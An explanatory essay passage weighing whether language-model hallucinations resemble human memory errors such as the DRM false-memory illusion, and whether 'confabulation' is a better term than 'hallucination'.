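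Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The further-trained models may simply have been better at following an instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training. TruthRL's results are better evidence that incentives matter because it did change the reward, although for factual questions rather than citations.

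Incentives explain the DRM illusion poorly, since Roediger and McDermott's students produced the lures even though they were told not to guess. Overclaiming is closer to what Kalai and colleagues describe, because people claim less when they know some items are fake.

### Is "confabulation" a better word?

In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) cites a description of it as "honest lying". Confabulation usually follows brain damage, and its causes are still unclear. Doctors call it "provoked" when it comes in response to a question, and most hallucinations also arise this way.

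*Confabulation* (2024) prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination" because "hallucination" suggests that a model perceives something and may stigmatise people with mental illness. "Confabulation" also signals that there is no malicious intent. But the paper acknowledges that both words come from psychiatry and treat the model as if it were a person. Calling confabulation "honest lying" requires someone who believes what they say, and *Null-Shot Learners* does suggest that models "may honestly believe" in a part of the prompt that doesn't exist. Neither word is a clear favourite among researchers. In one survey cited by *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 40.46% preferred "fabrication".

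AI researchers also disagree about which errors "confabulation" covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* defines it as an answer that stays wrong however one asks the question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines it as an answer given without enough knowledge, which tends to change from one attempt to the next. If a model gives three different wrong birthdays for the same person, its answers could fit both definitions. A wrong answer that never changes fits only the first, and an answer that is sometimes right fits only the second.

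"Confabulation" accurately describes a guess that fills a gap in knowledge, such as an invented birthday. It fits less well when a model has the relevant facts and still chooses the wrong scientist, because the word implies a gap that may not exist. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but it now implies little about the cause.

### Can a shared problem justify the comparison?

Even identical errors would not prove that people and language models make them in the same way. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* notes that memory models with incompatible assumptions can reproduce the same human results. The paper also counts it as human-like that the language model recognises fewer facts correctly as the list gets longer. But by the standard of the human research it reviews, this decline is a difference, because list length has little or no effect on people in well-controlled recognition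 tests.

The paper also defends the comparison using an approach called rational analysis, which treats human memory as adapted to predict which information a person will need next, given what is happening now. Pretraining gives a language model a similar task, predicting the next token. A brain and a neural network that solve the same problem may arrive at similar solutions and make similar errors. If *bed*, *rest* and *tired* usually come with *sleep*, a good predictor should anticipate *sleep* when they appear, and this occasionally produces a false memory.

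This is a good reason to try psychologists' tests on models, and it can explain why both systems favour familiar and strongly associated answers. It is a weaker reason to expect the same remedies to work, since a remedy has to act on the mechanism. The problems also differ at the moment of the test. A person in a DRM experiment has to say which words were on the list, not which words usually go with them, and people and models have very different ways of checking their answers.

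The defence can be tested. If human memory and language models both adapt to their experience, each should make errors that reflect its own experience. Researchers could build lists of words that often occur together in a model's training text but that people rarely associate. Those lists should mislead the model more than they mislead people, while lists of words that people often associate but that rarely occur together in the text should mislead people more.
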